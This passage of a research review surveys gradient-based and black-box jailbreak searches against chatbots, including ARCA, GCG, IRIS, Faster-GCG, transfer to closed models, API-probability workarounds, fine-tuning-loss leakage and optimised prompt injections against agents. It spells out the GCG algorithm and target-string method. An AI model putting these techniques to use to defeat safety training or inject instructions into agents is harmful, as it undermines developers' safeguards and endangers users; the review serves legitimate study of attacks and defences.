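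ARCA also improves on the swap formula. In the example above, "river" looked promising only because the program measured the slope at the current token, far from where "river" lies. ARCA averages the slopes at several randomly chosen tokens instead. Jones and colleagues suggest that this better approximates the loss across the whole vocabulary. The program can compute the gradients in a single batch, so averaging adds little work.

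Jones and colleagues tested how often each method could find prompts that made GPT-2 produce short toxic phrases from online comments. For phrases of three tokens, every method failed more often than it succeeded. But there may have been some phrases that no prompt could produce, so they also calculated success rates using only phrases for which at least one run of any method had found a prompt. By this measure, ARCA succeeded 58% of the time, AutoPrompt 29% and GBDA 4%.

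This adjustment allows a fair comparison of the three methods, but it can't measure their absolute performance, because a phrase drops out of the calculation if all three miss a prompt that exists for it.

Jones and colleagues also tried 100 of their GPT-2 prompts on GPT-3, which they could use only as a service. Its output began with the same token in half the cases and was toxic in a fifth. They left auditing such models directly, without gradients, for future work.

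### The failure on a chatbot in June 2023

Carlini and colleagues then tested ARCA and GBDA in a more realistic setting. Jones and colleagues had let the attacker control the text immediately before the model's output, but chatbot software adds a marker after the user's message to open the assistant's turn. The user can't remove this marker, so the attacker's text has to influence the output from further away.

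The team took harmless conversations from a public dataset, added up to 30 adversarial tokens before or after the user's question, and tried to make the model produce a particular toxic phrase of one to three tokens. An attempt succeeded if the phrase appeared anywhere in the reply. This was a generous test, since it counted a reply in which the model swore as instructed and then explained that it was joking.

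They attacked GPT-2, Meta's LLaMA, and Vicuna, a chatbot based on LLaMA. Only Vicuna had training intended to prevent toxic output.

| Model | ARCA, tokens before the question | ARCA, tokens after | GBDA, tokens before | GBDA, tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67% | 84% | 12% | 16% |
| LLaMA | 2% | 61% | 1% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

With the adversarial tokens after the question, ARCA succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2 and 61% on LLaMA, but only 8% on Vicuna. This suggests that safety training works, but the results with the tokens before the question make that less convincing. In that position, LLaMA resisted the attack at least as well as Vicuna despite having no safety training, so something other than refusals must have stopped ARCA. The distance between the adversarial tokens and the reply is a likely cause.

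Carlini and colleagues set out two possible explanations for the failures on Vicuna: the model might really be robust, or the attacks might be too weak to tell. To decide between them, they needed problems that they knew had solutions, so that any failure would be the fault of the search. They built such problems with brute force:

1. Take a short piece of text from Wikipedia, such as one ending in "Barack".
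2. Put huge numbers of different token sequences in front of it, either every possible sequence of a given length or a random million, and record how GPT-2 continues each one.
3. Look for texts that GPT-2 almost always continues in the same way, with rare exceptions. After "Barack" it nearly always writes "Obama", but if the earlier text opens a bracket just before the name, it may close the bracket instead.
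4. Make the rarest continuation the target, and ask the attack to find any sequence that produces it.

The team chose harmless continuations as targets, with a probability of about one in a million. They made eight sets of these problems, varying the length of the target and the number of tokens the attacker controlled, from 2 to 20. Because the brute-force search had already found at least one solution to every problem, a perfect attack would score 100%. In case the original limits were too strict, the team also ran the attacks with up to ten times as many tokens.

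| Tokens the attack could use | Problems ARCA solved | Problems GBDA solved |
|---|---|---|
| Original number | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| 2 times as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| 5 times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| 10 times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

On GPT-2, ARCA missed nearly nine solutions in ten, and still missed more than two thirds when it had ten times the space. Robustness can't explain these failures, because the solutions existed and GPT-2 was a small model with no safety training to get in the way. ARCA would probably miss most solutions on Vicuna too, if any existed, so its low success rate there is about what one would expect whether or not Vicuna was robust.

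This doesn't prove that Vicuna had a weakness for the searches to find. The team ran the brute-force test only on GPT-2, because it took too much computation for larger models, and making a model close a bracket is different from making it break a rule. Stronger evidence came from images. Models that accept pictures convert them into vectors and feed these to the language model alongside the embeddings of the text. By altering the pictures, the team made all four systems they tested produce toxic phrases, with a 100% success rate. One of these systems, Mini GPT-4, used Vicuna with its weights unchanged. So some input vectors could make a model with safety training misbehave. But real tokens correspond to only a few of the possible vectors, so there might be no combination of tokens that has the same effect.

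Carlini and colleagues therefore only conjectured that a better text search might be able to make such models produce harmful output. They also recommended against treating an attack as reliable until it could pass their brute-force tests. They noted that ARCA and GBDA had largely succeeded at the easier tasks they were designed for. Few people had needed a stronger search while the usual targets were classifiers and models like GPT-2, on which ARCA worked 84% of the time. Two members of the team, Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr, co-wrote the GCG paper, which appeared a month later.

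## The GCG experiments of July 2023 and the dispute over transfer

A month after ARCA and GBDA failed on Vicuna, GCG got the same chatbot to comply with nearly every harmful request. Zou and colleagues also found that strings optimised on Vicuna often worked on ChatGPT, whose weights they couldn't see. Other researchers soon confirmed that GCG works on chatbots like Vicuna, but they disagree about how often its strings transfer to other models. If transfer is rare, developers can prevent most gradient-based attacks by keeping their weights private.

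### How the algorithm works

Suppose a cooking website's chatbot refuses to discuss anything but food, and a user wants it to explain the tides. The user asks how tides work, adds a suffix, and wants the reply to begin "Sure, here is how tides work". GCG starts with a meaningless suffix, such as 20 exclamation marks, and improves it step by step. With the settings that Zou and colleagues used, and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, it works like this:

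1. Run the model on the question and suffix, and compute the token-forcing loss for the target sentence.
2. Compute the gradient of this loss with respect to the row of zeros and a single one that represents each suffix token. This gives 32,000 numbers for each position, one for every possible replacement.
3. At each position, shortlist the 256 tokens with the most negative gradients. The 20 shortlists contain 5,120 swaps in total.
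4. Draw 512 of these swaps at random, each time choosing a position and then a token from its shortlist.
5. Run the model on all 512 altered suffixes to find their true losses.
6. Adopt the suffix with the lowest loss and return to step 1, for 500 rounds.

The program uses the gradient only to make the shortlists, then chooses a swap by testing candidates directly. Testing all 5,120 would take ten times as long, so it tests a random 512. In the published algorithm, it adopts the best of these even if they are all worse than the current suffix, so the loss can rise from one round to the next. For their transfer tests, the team kept the suffix with the lowest loss from each run.

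AutoPrompt differs in step 4, where it runs all of a round's tests on one position. For example, a three-token suffix might have a loss of 3.0, and the best swap at each position might reduce it to 2.9, 2.8 and 2.1 respectively. If AutoPrompt happens to choose the first position, it can't get the loss below 2.9 in that round. GCG spreads its tests over all three positions, so it has a good chance of finding a swap that brings the loss close to 2.1.

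To find a universal suffix, the program limits the size of each request's gradient so that no single request dominates, then sums the losses and gradients for several requests. It starts with one request and adds the next only when the suffix works on all the earlier ones, which gave better results than optimising for every request from the start. The program can also sum losses and gradients across models, as long as the models share a vocabulary, so that their gradients refer to the same tokens.

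Zou and colleagues chose a target sentence, such as "Sure, here is how tides work", that commits the model to answering the question but leaves the rest of the answer open. A complete answer would have been a worse target because a request has many acceptable answers, and the one they wrote down might be unlikely for a particular model. It would also have tied the suffix to a single request. If the target had been only the word "Sure", the search might have found a suffix that changed the subject, for instance by telling the model to forget the question and tell a joke. People who wrote jailbreaks by hand had already tried telling chatbots to begin with "Sure". GCG instead searches for any tokens that make the target sentence likely.

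### Results on Vicuna and Llama 2

To measure success, the team built AdvBench, which contains 500 harmful strings and 500 harmful requests (520 in the version that later researchers use). The model must reproduce the strings, which average 16 tokens, exactly. For the requests, an attack succeeds if the model makes a reasonable attempt to comply. The team wrote 100 of the strings and 50 of the requests, then used them as examples for an uncensored relative of Vicuna, which generated the benchmark's entries.

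The GCG experiments of July 2023 targeted the 7-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna and Llama 2 Chat, a Meta chatbot with more thorough safety training than Vicuna. Every attack method could change 20 tokens and ran for 500 steps.

| Task | Model | GBDA | AutoPrompt | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reproduce an exact string | Vicuna | 0% | 25% | 88% |
| Reproduce an exact string | Llama 2 | 0% | 3% | 57% |
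| Comply with a request, using a suffix made for it | Vicuna | 4% | 95% | 99% |
| Comply with a request, using a suffix made for it | Llama 2 | 0% | 45% | 56% |
| Comply with a new request, using one universal suffix | Vicuna | 6% | 98% | 98% |
| Comply with a new request, using one universal suffix | Llama 2 | 0% | 35% | 84% |

GCG did best or tied for best on every task, but the comparison may be slightly unfair to AutoPrompt. Zou and colleagues gave both methods 512 tests per step and shortlists of 256 tokens, but AutoPrompt uses only one shortlist in each step. If they applied these settings literally, at least half of AutoPrompt's tests were repeats. This could account for some of the gap on Llama 2, but probably not all of it.

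The table also helps to explain why GCG succeeded only in 2023, although it closely resembles AutoPrompt, a method from 2020. AutoPrompt itself got Vicuna to comply with 95% of requests. The choice of target probably contributed more to that result than the search algorithm, which can't be the main reason because ARCA had beaten AutoPrompt in earlier tests and still failed on Vicuna in June. In those June tests, Carlini and colleagues had tried to make the chatbot insert a particular toxic phrase into a harmless conversation. The July target was "Sure, here is", which chatbots often write anyway. An easy target was not enough by itself, since GBDA had the same one and failed almost completely. On harder tasks, such as producing exact strings or anything involving Llama 2, GCG's practice of comparing all positions usually made a large difference.

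Zou and colleagues also suspect that researchers kept their old aversion to gibberish after chatbots arrived. In any case, nobody could have done the experiment on Vicuna much sooner, because the model was released in March 2023.

In the table's Llama 2 results, a single suffix optimised on 25 requests worked on 84% of new requests, while suffixes made for individual requests worked on only 56% of them. This looks odd because one would expect a custom-made suffix to do better than a general one. The same oddity reappeared in 2024, in the argument over transfer.

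### Transfer to closed models

For the transfer tests, the team made three suffixes. Two came from separate runs on the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of Vicuna, and the third came from a run that added two sizes of Guanaco, another open-weight chatbot. The team tested the suffixes on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two generations of Anthropic's Claude, and Google's PaLM 2, using 388 requests that had not been used in the optimisation.

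| Text added to the request | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 1 | Claude 2 | PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.8% | 8.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| "Sure, here's" | 5.7% | 13.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Better of the two Vicuna suffixes | 34.3% | 34.5% | 2.6% | 0% | 31.7% |
| Suffix from Vicuna and Guanaco | 47.4% | 29.1% | 37.6% | 1.8% | 36.1% |
| All three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
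| Any of these four suffixes | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

(The paper's running text gives slightly different figures for the last row, including 87.9% for GPT-3.5 and 53.6% for GPT-4.)

The bottom row shows the results when an attacker can try up to four suffixes on each request and needs only one to work. A single short suffix succeeded less than half the time on every closed model. PaLM 2 was also scored more leniently than the others, because the team sampled eight replies and counted a success if any of them complied. Even so, the results were remarkable, since nobody had optimised the suffixes on these models.

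In the run on four models, transfer success rose for roughly the first half and then declined, even though the loss on the source models was still falling slightly. The later token swaps seem to have exploited peculiarities of Vicuna and Guanaco. Joining suffixes together nearly doubled the success rate on GPT-3.5, but GPT-4 more often failed to parse the longer input and replied with a request for clarification.

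Some successes needed a person's help. One member of the team spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that GPT-3.5 still refused, for example by asking for a tutorial instead of instructions, and GPT-3.5 then answered nearly all of them. The paper's opening example of a harmful reply from Claude 2 followed a word game that replaced key terms in the request. Claude's chat website appeared to filter some requests before they reached the model, so part of the model's apparent robustness may have come from the filter.

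Before publication, the team shared preliminary results with OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, and they expected their printed examples to stop working. They published the full method, arguing that it was simple enough for others to discover and that hand-written jailbreaks were already widespread. Disclosing the results was reasonable, but it makes them harder to check. If a string fails on a closed model today, the model may be robust or the company may have blocked that string.

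### Was ChatGPT an unusually easy target?

Zou and colleagues noticed that the attack worked less often on newer models, with fewer successes on GPT-4 than on GPT-3.5 and very few on Claude 2. Better safety training would explain this, but they suggested another reason. Vicuna's developers had trained it on conversations with ChatGPT, making it roughly a distilled copy of GPT-3.5. Researchers working on images had found that attacks transfer especially well between a model and its distilled copies. If that was the reason, ChatGPT was a lucky choice of target, and Claude 2 might have looked just as weak if the team had started from a copy of Claude.

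Their own figures only partly support the distillation explanation. The better Vicuna suffix worked equally often on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although distillation should have made it work clearly more often on GPT-3.5. That difference appeared only when they added Guanaco or combined suffixes. They also optimised suffixes on versions of LLaMA trained on Claude's replies, and these had a higher average success rate on closed models than suffixes from the other sources. But that average covers several targets, so it doesn't show whether the suffixes worked better on Claude itself.

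*LoFT* (2023) offers a more direct test. It trains the stand-in model on the target's answers to questions similar to the harmful ones, then attacks the stand-in. This raised the attack's success rate by 39 percentage points on ChatGPT, 7 on GPT-4 and half a point on Claude. The small gain on Claude suggests that the lack of a good stand-in wasn't the only thing protecting it.

The best evidence for the distillation explanation comes from Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*. They first compared 20 open-weight models. For each of 10,000 harmless prompts, they found the 100 other prompts that each model represented most similarly, then measured how much each pair of models' lists overlapped. They also ran 10,329 known jailbreak prompts on every model. Transfer varied widely between less similar models but was never weak between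 models with very similar representations.

This correlation could have some other cause, so Angell and colleagues made models more similar on purpose. In three pairs of models from different families, they trained one model on the other's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, adding some of the trained model's own refusals so that it would keep refusing harmful requests. They ran GCG on this model before and after the training. In all three pairs, the suffixes found after training transferred better to the other model, even though the training hadn't required asking that model any harmful questions.

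The experiment shows that copying a model's harmless behaviour is enough to reveal more of its weaknesses. This makes Zou and colleagues' explanation, that distillation caused ChatGPT's weakness in 2023, much more plausible. It doesn't prove it, because all the models in the experiment had public weights and GCG was used with a different target text, taken from the source model's own answer after the researchers had disabled its refusals. Zou and colleagues' results on GPT-3.5 were probably a poor guide to how well GCG would do on an unrelated chatbot.

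### Universal or not?

Nine months after GCG appeared, Meade, Patel and Reddy tested transfer on 13 open-weight models in *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (2024). They optimised three suffixes on each combination of Vicuna and Guanaco that Zou and colleagues had used, and reported the average increase in harmful replies. The suffixes sometimes worked on Guanaco and on MPT, an open chatbot from MosaicML. On average, they had no effect on the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Google's Gemma, or on the newer of two Starling models.

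Meade and colleagues attribute the pattern to the kind of safety training. Llama 2, Gemma and Starling had learned from preferences between answers, while the other models had at most learned to imitate example answers. To test this, they trained copies of the original Llama 2 on example answers in several ways, including with replies from Llama 2 Chat. Some of these models refused ordinary harmful requests almost as reliably as the preference-trained chatbots, but GCG broke them within the first few steps.

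Optimising directly on models with preference training didn't produce transferable suffixes either. Suffixes from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat failed on the 13-billion version, and vice versa. In many cases there was little to transfer, because the attack had already failed on the model it was optimised on. Suffixes made for the larger Llama 2 raised its rate of harmful replies by only 4 points on average. When the team optimised on both sizes together, two of the three suffixes had no effect on either model.

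That December, Huang, Shah and colleagues reported what appeared to be the opposite result in a workshop paper, *Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, an early version of the paper that introduced IRIS. They wrote that GCG's suffixes are "inherently prompt-universal and transferable", even when the search uses one model and one request. They made a suffix for each of 50 AdvBench requests and tested every suffix on all 50 requests and on five open-weight models. For each combination of source and target, they reported the suffix that worked on the most requests.

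Choosing the best suffix led to much higher success rates. On Llama 2, suffixes succeeded on 34% of the requests they were made for, but the best one succeeded on 88% of all 50 requests. On Llama 3, the rate rose from 2% to 18%. The best transfer rates rose from 50% to 94% on Vicuna and from 22% to 82% on one version of Mistral, an open-weight model from the French company Mistral. On Llama 2 and Llama 3, transfer improved but remained fairly low.

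The three studies differ in almost every part of the design:

| | Zou and colleagues | Meade and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models used to optimise a suffix | Two or four | One to four | One |
| Requests used to optimise a suffix | 25 | 25 | One |
| Suffixes from each source | One or two | Three | 50 |
| Main score | Best suffix, or any that works | Average suffix | Best suffix |
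| Judge | Refusal phrases | Llama Guard | Llama Guard 2 |
| Open-weight targets | Mostly without preference training | 13 models, six with preference training | Vicuna, two versions of Mistral, Llama 2 and Llama 3 |

Differences in how success was judged may explain part of the gap between the results of Zou and colleagues and those of Meade and colleagues. Zou and colleagues searched responses for refusal phrases, while Meade and colleagues used Llama Guard, a model that Meta trained to recognise harmful content. Angell and colleagues found that weak judges greatly overestimate transfer. But the choice of judge can't explain much of the disagreement between the two 2024 papers, since both used versions of Llama Guard.

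How they summarised the suffixes matters more. Suppose a search produces ten suffixes, nine that work on 10% of requests and one that works on 90%. The average success rate is 18% and the best is 90%, and a paper could truthfully report either. Huang and colleagues say in the 2025 version of their paper that fewer than 10% of suffixes are universal and transferable. If one suffix in ten is strong, someone who makes three has a 73% chance of getting no strong ones, while someone who makes 50 will almost certainly get at least one. Meade and colleagues used several requests for each suffix, so their odds may have been different, but the results of three runs would still depend heavily on luck.

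Both ways of scoring match a realistic attacker. Someone who can submit only one string, and can't test it first, should expect roughly the average result. An attacker who wants the best suffix for a particular target has to try them all on it, which took 2,500 attempts per target in this experiment. Huang and colleagues also chose each winning suffix using the same 50 requests they scored it on, so their open-weight figures are probably somewhat too high. They corrected this in their tests on closed models by using new requests.

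The papers contradict each other less than their titles and abstracts suggest. Meade and colleagues state that their results don't conflict with the GCG paper's. They reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They say that transferable suffixes may exist for models with preference training, and that their claim is about how reliably GCG finds them. They have since changed their paper's title to the more neutral *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models*. Huang and colleagues found only limited transfer to Llama 2 and Llama 3. They cite Meade and colleagues as having disproved the idea that GCG *can't* transfer widely, which is the reverse of what that paper argues and presumably a slip.

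Huang and colleagues found that a randomly chosen suffix made for a different request worked more often, on average, than the one GCG made for the request itself. This could hardly happen if GCG found the best possible suffix for each request, so it must miss many stronger strings, much as ARCA missed most of the known solutions in Carlini and colleagues' brute-force tests. Repeating the search with ten random seeds gave suffixes of very different strength, and some requests consistently produced better suffixes than others. These differences in strength probably explain why a universal suffix had beaten custom-made ones on Llama 2 in the original GCG results.

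### Larger samples

Later experiments support the view that strong suffixes exist but are rare. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), made 100 suffixes and picked out one that worked on a wide range of requests. They had hoped to study more suffixes and models, but found universal and transferable suffixes hard to obtain. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) examines 1,200 suffixes, each made for one request to a small Gemma model. Most also worked on other requests, but a suffix could qualify by working on just 2% of the 741 requests tested, so the result could support either side of the dispute.

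The largest study is *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati and colleagues, 2025). The team, which includes GCG co-author Zico Kolter, ran GCG 100 times on each of 100 requests, making 10,000 suffixes for each of four models. Again, some suffixes failed on the request they were made for but worked on others. Suffixes from Llama 3.2, which was harder to break, worked on Qwen 2.5 much more often than Qwen's worked on Llama. An attacker may therefore do better to develop suffixes on a model that is hard to break than on an easy one like Vicuna.

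Ball and colleagues also looked for properties that predict transfer. They used Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction, the difference between a model's average internal activity on harmful requests and on harmless ones. A suffix was more likely to work on other requests if it moved the model's activity further away from refusal. Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one mattered much less. This fits the idea that the best suffixes weaken refusal in general, while less effective ones only make a particular opening to the response more likely.

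IRIS applies this idea by adding a penalty for activity along the refusal direction to GCG's loss. Huang and colleagues optimised suffixes on Llama 3 with and without the penalty, then tried them on OpenAI's models. Ordinary GCG succeeded 20% of the time on GPT-3.5, 2% on GPT-4o and 0% on GPT-4. With IRIS, the success rates were 86%, 22% and 30%, so the standard loss caused at least part of GCG's poor transfer. The paper's higher headline figures, such as 76% on GPT-4o, come from combining IRIS with AutoDAN, which starts from readable prompts written by people.

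The choice of source model also seems to matter. According to an early abstract of the workshop paper, the best of 50 ordinary GCG suffixes from Llama 2 worked on half of all requests to GPT-3.5, compared with 20% for suffixes from Llama 3. GPT-3.5 may have been fairly easy to attack even without a distilled copy, provided the attacker could try enough suffixes.

All these experiments concern jailbreaks. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, tested transfer with prompt injections, which avoids the problem of unreliable judges. They hid instructions in the emails, files and messages that an AI agent reads while doing a task, then checked whether the agent had actually carried out the attacker's action, such as sending an email. GCG optimised 15 tokens before the instruction and 15 after it. On one set of tasks this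 arrangement succeeded about 14% of the time, compared with 3% when all 30 tokens came afterwards, so the usual suffix may not be the best format. (*Beyond Suffixes* (2026) also compares tokens before and after the request, for jailbreaks.)

Hofer and colleagues optimised on Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, and made transfer more likely by selecting only tasks and runs in which the attack had worked on that model. Universal injections succeeded 47.5% of the time on Qwen3-4B, 36.0% on a Qwen model eight times the size, and 22% to 30% on two much larger ones. Transfer within the Qwen family was much better than Meade and colleagues saw within the Llama 2 family, perhaps because Meade's team had included suffixes that didn't work on the model they were optimised on.

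Outside the Qwen family, the same injections mostly failed. They worked 7.7% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Flash and less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5, even though the method was close to the one that had worked on ChatGPT in 2023. Hofer and colleagues used one small source model and GCG's usual loss, so an attacker with IRIS or a closer copy of the target might do better.

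## How much model access and computing the attacks need

GCG needs access to a model's weights, but it takes less computing than many people assume. A standard search takes under an hour on one gaming graphics card, and during 2024 several teams made it up to ten times faster. Those savings came before the strongest criticism of token searches in 2025, so they don't easily explain why attention returned. The release of new open-weight models is a better explanation, though sometimes the only evidence for it is that an attack appeared soon after a release.

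### Open weights

From 2023, developers published the weights of more and better chatbots, while companies with closed models reduced the information that their services returned.

| Date | Change in access | Attacks that followed | Evidence of a connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| February and March 2023 | LLaMA and Vicuna appear | ARCA and GBDA on both in June, GCG on Vicuna in July | The attacks need weights |
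| July 2023 | Llama 2 appears | GCG, the same month | The attack needs weights |
| September 2023 | OpenAI stops reporting probabilities for text in the prompt | Searches that use a workaround, February 2024 | The attackers explain the workaround |
| March 2024 | OpenAI closes the workaround | Random search on the remaining probabilities, April 2024 | Timing only |
| August 2025 | gpt-oss appears | GCG, the same month | Timing, and a stated interest in larger models |
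| February 2026 | Qwen3.5 appears | Faster-GCG, later in 2026 | Timing only |

The attacks of 2023 clearly depended on released model weights, since ARCA, GBDA and GCG all compute gradients. It is less clear that the release of gpt-oss prompted the study by Tan and colleagues, though it may have decided which model they attacked. They say they wanted to test a larger model because most earlier studies had used ones with 3 to 13 billion parameters, but large targets had been available since at least July 2023, when Llama 2 came out in a 70-billion-parameter version. They also present their attack as the first direct use of GCG on a model with 20 billion parameters, although Hayase, Borevkovic and colleagues (2024), in *Query-Based Adversarial Prompt Generation*, had already run a version of GCG on a 33-billion-parameter Vicuna.

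The only evidence involving Qwen3.5 is the timing of its inclusion. *Faster-GCG* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) included it in a 2026 revision, but any revision that year would probably have added a recent model. The paper also used gpt-oss-20b, but only to judge replies.

### Searches that need only probabilities

GCG uses gradients only to shortlist candidates, so an attacker can do without them if another method can suggest candidates or if random ones are good enough. In February 2023, before GCG was published, *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models* adapted a gradient-free search from image attacks to prompts.

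Hayase and colleagues' program scores thousands of altered prompts on a small open-weight model, sends the 32 most promising to the closed service, and uses the probabilities the service returns to decide which to keep. Transfer requires a stand-in model with weaknesses similar to the target's, but here the small model only has to identify promising prompts. The team used a version of Mistral with no safety training.

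They tried to make OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct reproduce AdvBench's harmful strings exactly. The attack succeeded on 79.6% of the strings for at most 10 cents each, and on 86.0% for at most 20 cents. The whole experiment cost $80. However, the starting prompt produced 28% of the strings before any search. When the team started from random text instead, the attack succeeded on only 2 of 20 strings.

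Hayase and colleagues also measured how much the gradient helps on Vicuna. By concentrating each step's tests on one promising position, they roughly halved the number of tests that GCG needed. When they removed the gradient and chose replacement tokens at random, the search lost some of this gain but still did about 30% better than the original GCG.

Li and colleagues found a likely reason. They ranked the shortlisted tokens by gradient and by true loss, and measured an agreement of 0.044 between the two rankings, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. A token's position on the shortlist is therefore almost no guide to its true loss, although the shortlisted tokens may still be better than the rest of the vocabulary.

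*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) describes an even simpler search. The program changes a few neighbouring tokens at random and keeps the change if it makes a compliant first word more likely. One run makes at most 10,000 attempts, a twenty-fifth of GCG's usual limit, and most requests needed only one run. Because the search doesn't use gradients, it also takes less memory, which helps with large models. The team reports success on every request with the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, the 340-billion-parameter Nemotron and GPT-4o.

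The search only partly explains these results. Every attack also used a prompt template the team wrote by hand, and on GPT-3.5 the template alone reached 100% success. On the Llama models, the search relied on starting from a suffix that already worked on an easier request.

### How services restricted these searches

Until about September 2023, OpenAI's service reported probabilities for text in the prompt, so attackers could get the loss for any target phrase directly. According to Hayase and colleagues, attackers could still reconstruct the loss after that by combining two features, one that listed the most likely next tokens and one that let users make chosen tokens more likely. This took more computing because each token of the target needed a separate calculation.

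In March 2024, OpenAI stopped the second feature from affecting the first, probably in response to a different attack. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) had used the same features to recover the final layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. They report that OpenAI and Google both changed their services as a result. OpenAI's change also hindered token searches. Andriushchenko and colleagues describe the attack by Hayase and colleagues and a similar one, *PAL* (2024), as ineffective after the change. Hayase and colleagues, however, noted in May 2024 that attackers could still infer the probabilities at a much higher cost.

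Andriushchenko had already described a random search on GPT-4 in 2023, before the March restriction. The random search that Andriushchenko and colleagues published in April, a month after the restriction, still worked because it needs the probability of only one likely token, and OpenAI continued to report probabilities for the most likely ones. Anthropic reported no probabilities, so the team attacked Claude in other ways, mostly by writing the opening of the reply themselves, which Anthropic's service allowed.

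Attackers also got information from fine-tuning services, which let customers train their own versions of closed models. Labunets, Pandya and colleagues (2025), in *Fun-tuning*, noticed that Google's service reported a training loss, a measure of how far the model's output is from the text the customer wants. They kept the training so slight that the model hardly changed, which let them use the loss to guide a token search. Their prompt injections, each an ordinary written instruction with optimised tokens around it, succeeded on 65% to 82% of attempts against Gemini models. The team told Google about the attack in November 2024, and in early April 2025 Google limited the settings that had made the reported losses useful.

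In these cases, the people involved explain the link between the attacks and the restrictions, so the evidence for it isn't only timing. The restrictions also had drawbacks for ordinary customers. *PAL* acknowledges that its attack can't work on a service that offers neither probabilities nor a way to adjust them, but argues that removing both makes the service much less useful and does nothing to stop language-model attackers.

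### What a standard search costs

In each step, GCG tests 512 of the 640,000 possible swaps, or one in 1,250. Over 500 steps, it runs 256,000 tests to find one suffix. Li and colleagues timed this search on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, using an RTX 3090, a gaming graphics card. It took 49 minutes, or about 87 tests a second. At that speed, testing every possible swap in each of the 500 steps would take about six weeks.

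Other measurements differ widely. In *Sockpuppetting* (2026), attacking 100 requests took the equivalent of 18 to 24 hours on an A100, a data-centre card, or 11 to 14 minutes per request. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports roughly two hours per request using the original GCG code on an A100 or similar card, and *Iterative Self-Tuning LLMs for Enhanced Jailbreaking Capabilities* (2024) reports the same figure for a search of 1,000 steps. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (2024) reports the highest average, 12 hours on an A100. It attacked models with extra defensive training, which often required longer suffixes and more steps.

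Someone who wants a single jailbreak can easily run any of these searches. Computing time becomes a problem in research, where one experiment may need thousands of suffixes. At 49 minutes each, the 40,000 suffixes in Ball and colleagues' transfer study would take one gaming card nearly four years to generate. Developers who want to train a model against such attacks also need a constant supply of new attacks.

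Memory is a separate limit, because the whole model has to fit on the attacker's hardware. *SECA* (2025), which compares GCG with a method for provoking false answers, used four GPUs with about 24 gigabytes of memory each and could run GCG only on models with up to 8 billion parameters. It also reduced the search to 32 tests a step for 300 steps, a total of 9,600 tests, which is less than 4% of the standard number. A search this short may lead a researcher to underestimate GCG.

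### Faster versions

The largest claimed saving comes from *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024). It returns to fictitious mixtures of tokens, the approach with which GBDA had failed on chatbots. The program gives each position in the suffix a set of weights over the whole vocabulary, then repeats four steps:

1. Shift the weights in the direction that the gradient indicates.
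2. Correct them so that none is negative and they add up to one. For example, if three tokens now have weights of 0.9, 0.3 and −0.1, subtract 0.1 from each and replace any negative result with zero, which gives 0.8, 0.2 and 0.
3. Concentrate the weights on fewer tokens, so that the mixture comes closer to real text.
4. Take the token with the largest weight at each position, run the model on the resulting text, and save it if its loss is the lowest so far.

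Each step of Geisler and colleagues' method can change every position at once and needs only a few runs of the model, whereas GCG needs hundreds of runs to change one token. They report that their method matched GCG's results in as little as a tenth of the time. With 60 seconds per request on an A100, it succeeded on 87% of requests to Vicuna, compared with 83% for GCG and 40% for GBDA.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The team attacked 25 requests at once with the new method and divided the total time by 25, so someone with a single request wouldn't save as much time. They also tried 128 combinations of settings for their method on Vicuna, and didn't test it on Llama 2. Surprisingly, GCG could break Vicuna on most requests with less than 2% of its standard budget, at least when the team judged success by refusal phrases. At the reported speed of 0.3 steps a second, it had completed only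 about 18 steps in that minute, with 256 tests in each.

Faster-GCG keeps real tokens and makes three changes to GCG. It tests high-ranked candidates more often, never tests the same suffix twice (GCG wastes about 6% of its tests on repeats), and lowers the rank of tokens that are far from the current one. In the earlier HotFlip example, the gradient predicted a loss change of −1.5 for "river" and −1.0 for "lamp", but "river" was twice as far away and raised the loss. Adding one point per unit of distance changes the scores to 0.7 and 0.1, so "lamp" ranks first because its score is lower. With a penalty of this kind, the agreement between predicted and true rankings rose from 0.044 to 0.285.

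Li and colleagues compared the searches on Llama 2. They tried the ten best suffixes for each request and reported the success rate as the average of harmfulness scores from two judge models.

| Search | Tests per step | Time per request | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 512 | 49 minutes | 65.5% |
| GCG | 64 | 7 minutes | 58.2% |
| Faster-GCG | 64 | 7 minutes | 66.0% |
| GCG with probe sampling | 512 | 12 minutes | 56.8% |

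Faster-GCG matches the success rate of standard GCG in a seventh of the time. The time saving comes entirely from running fewer tests per step, which anyone can do in standard GCG by changing one setting. With 64 tests per step, standard GCG is as fast as Faster-GCG, and its success rate drops by only about 7 percentage points. Faster-GCG's new techniques make up for that drop.

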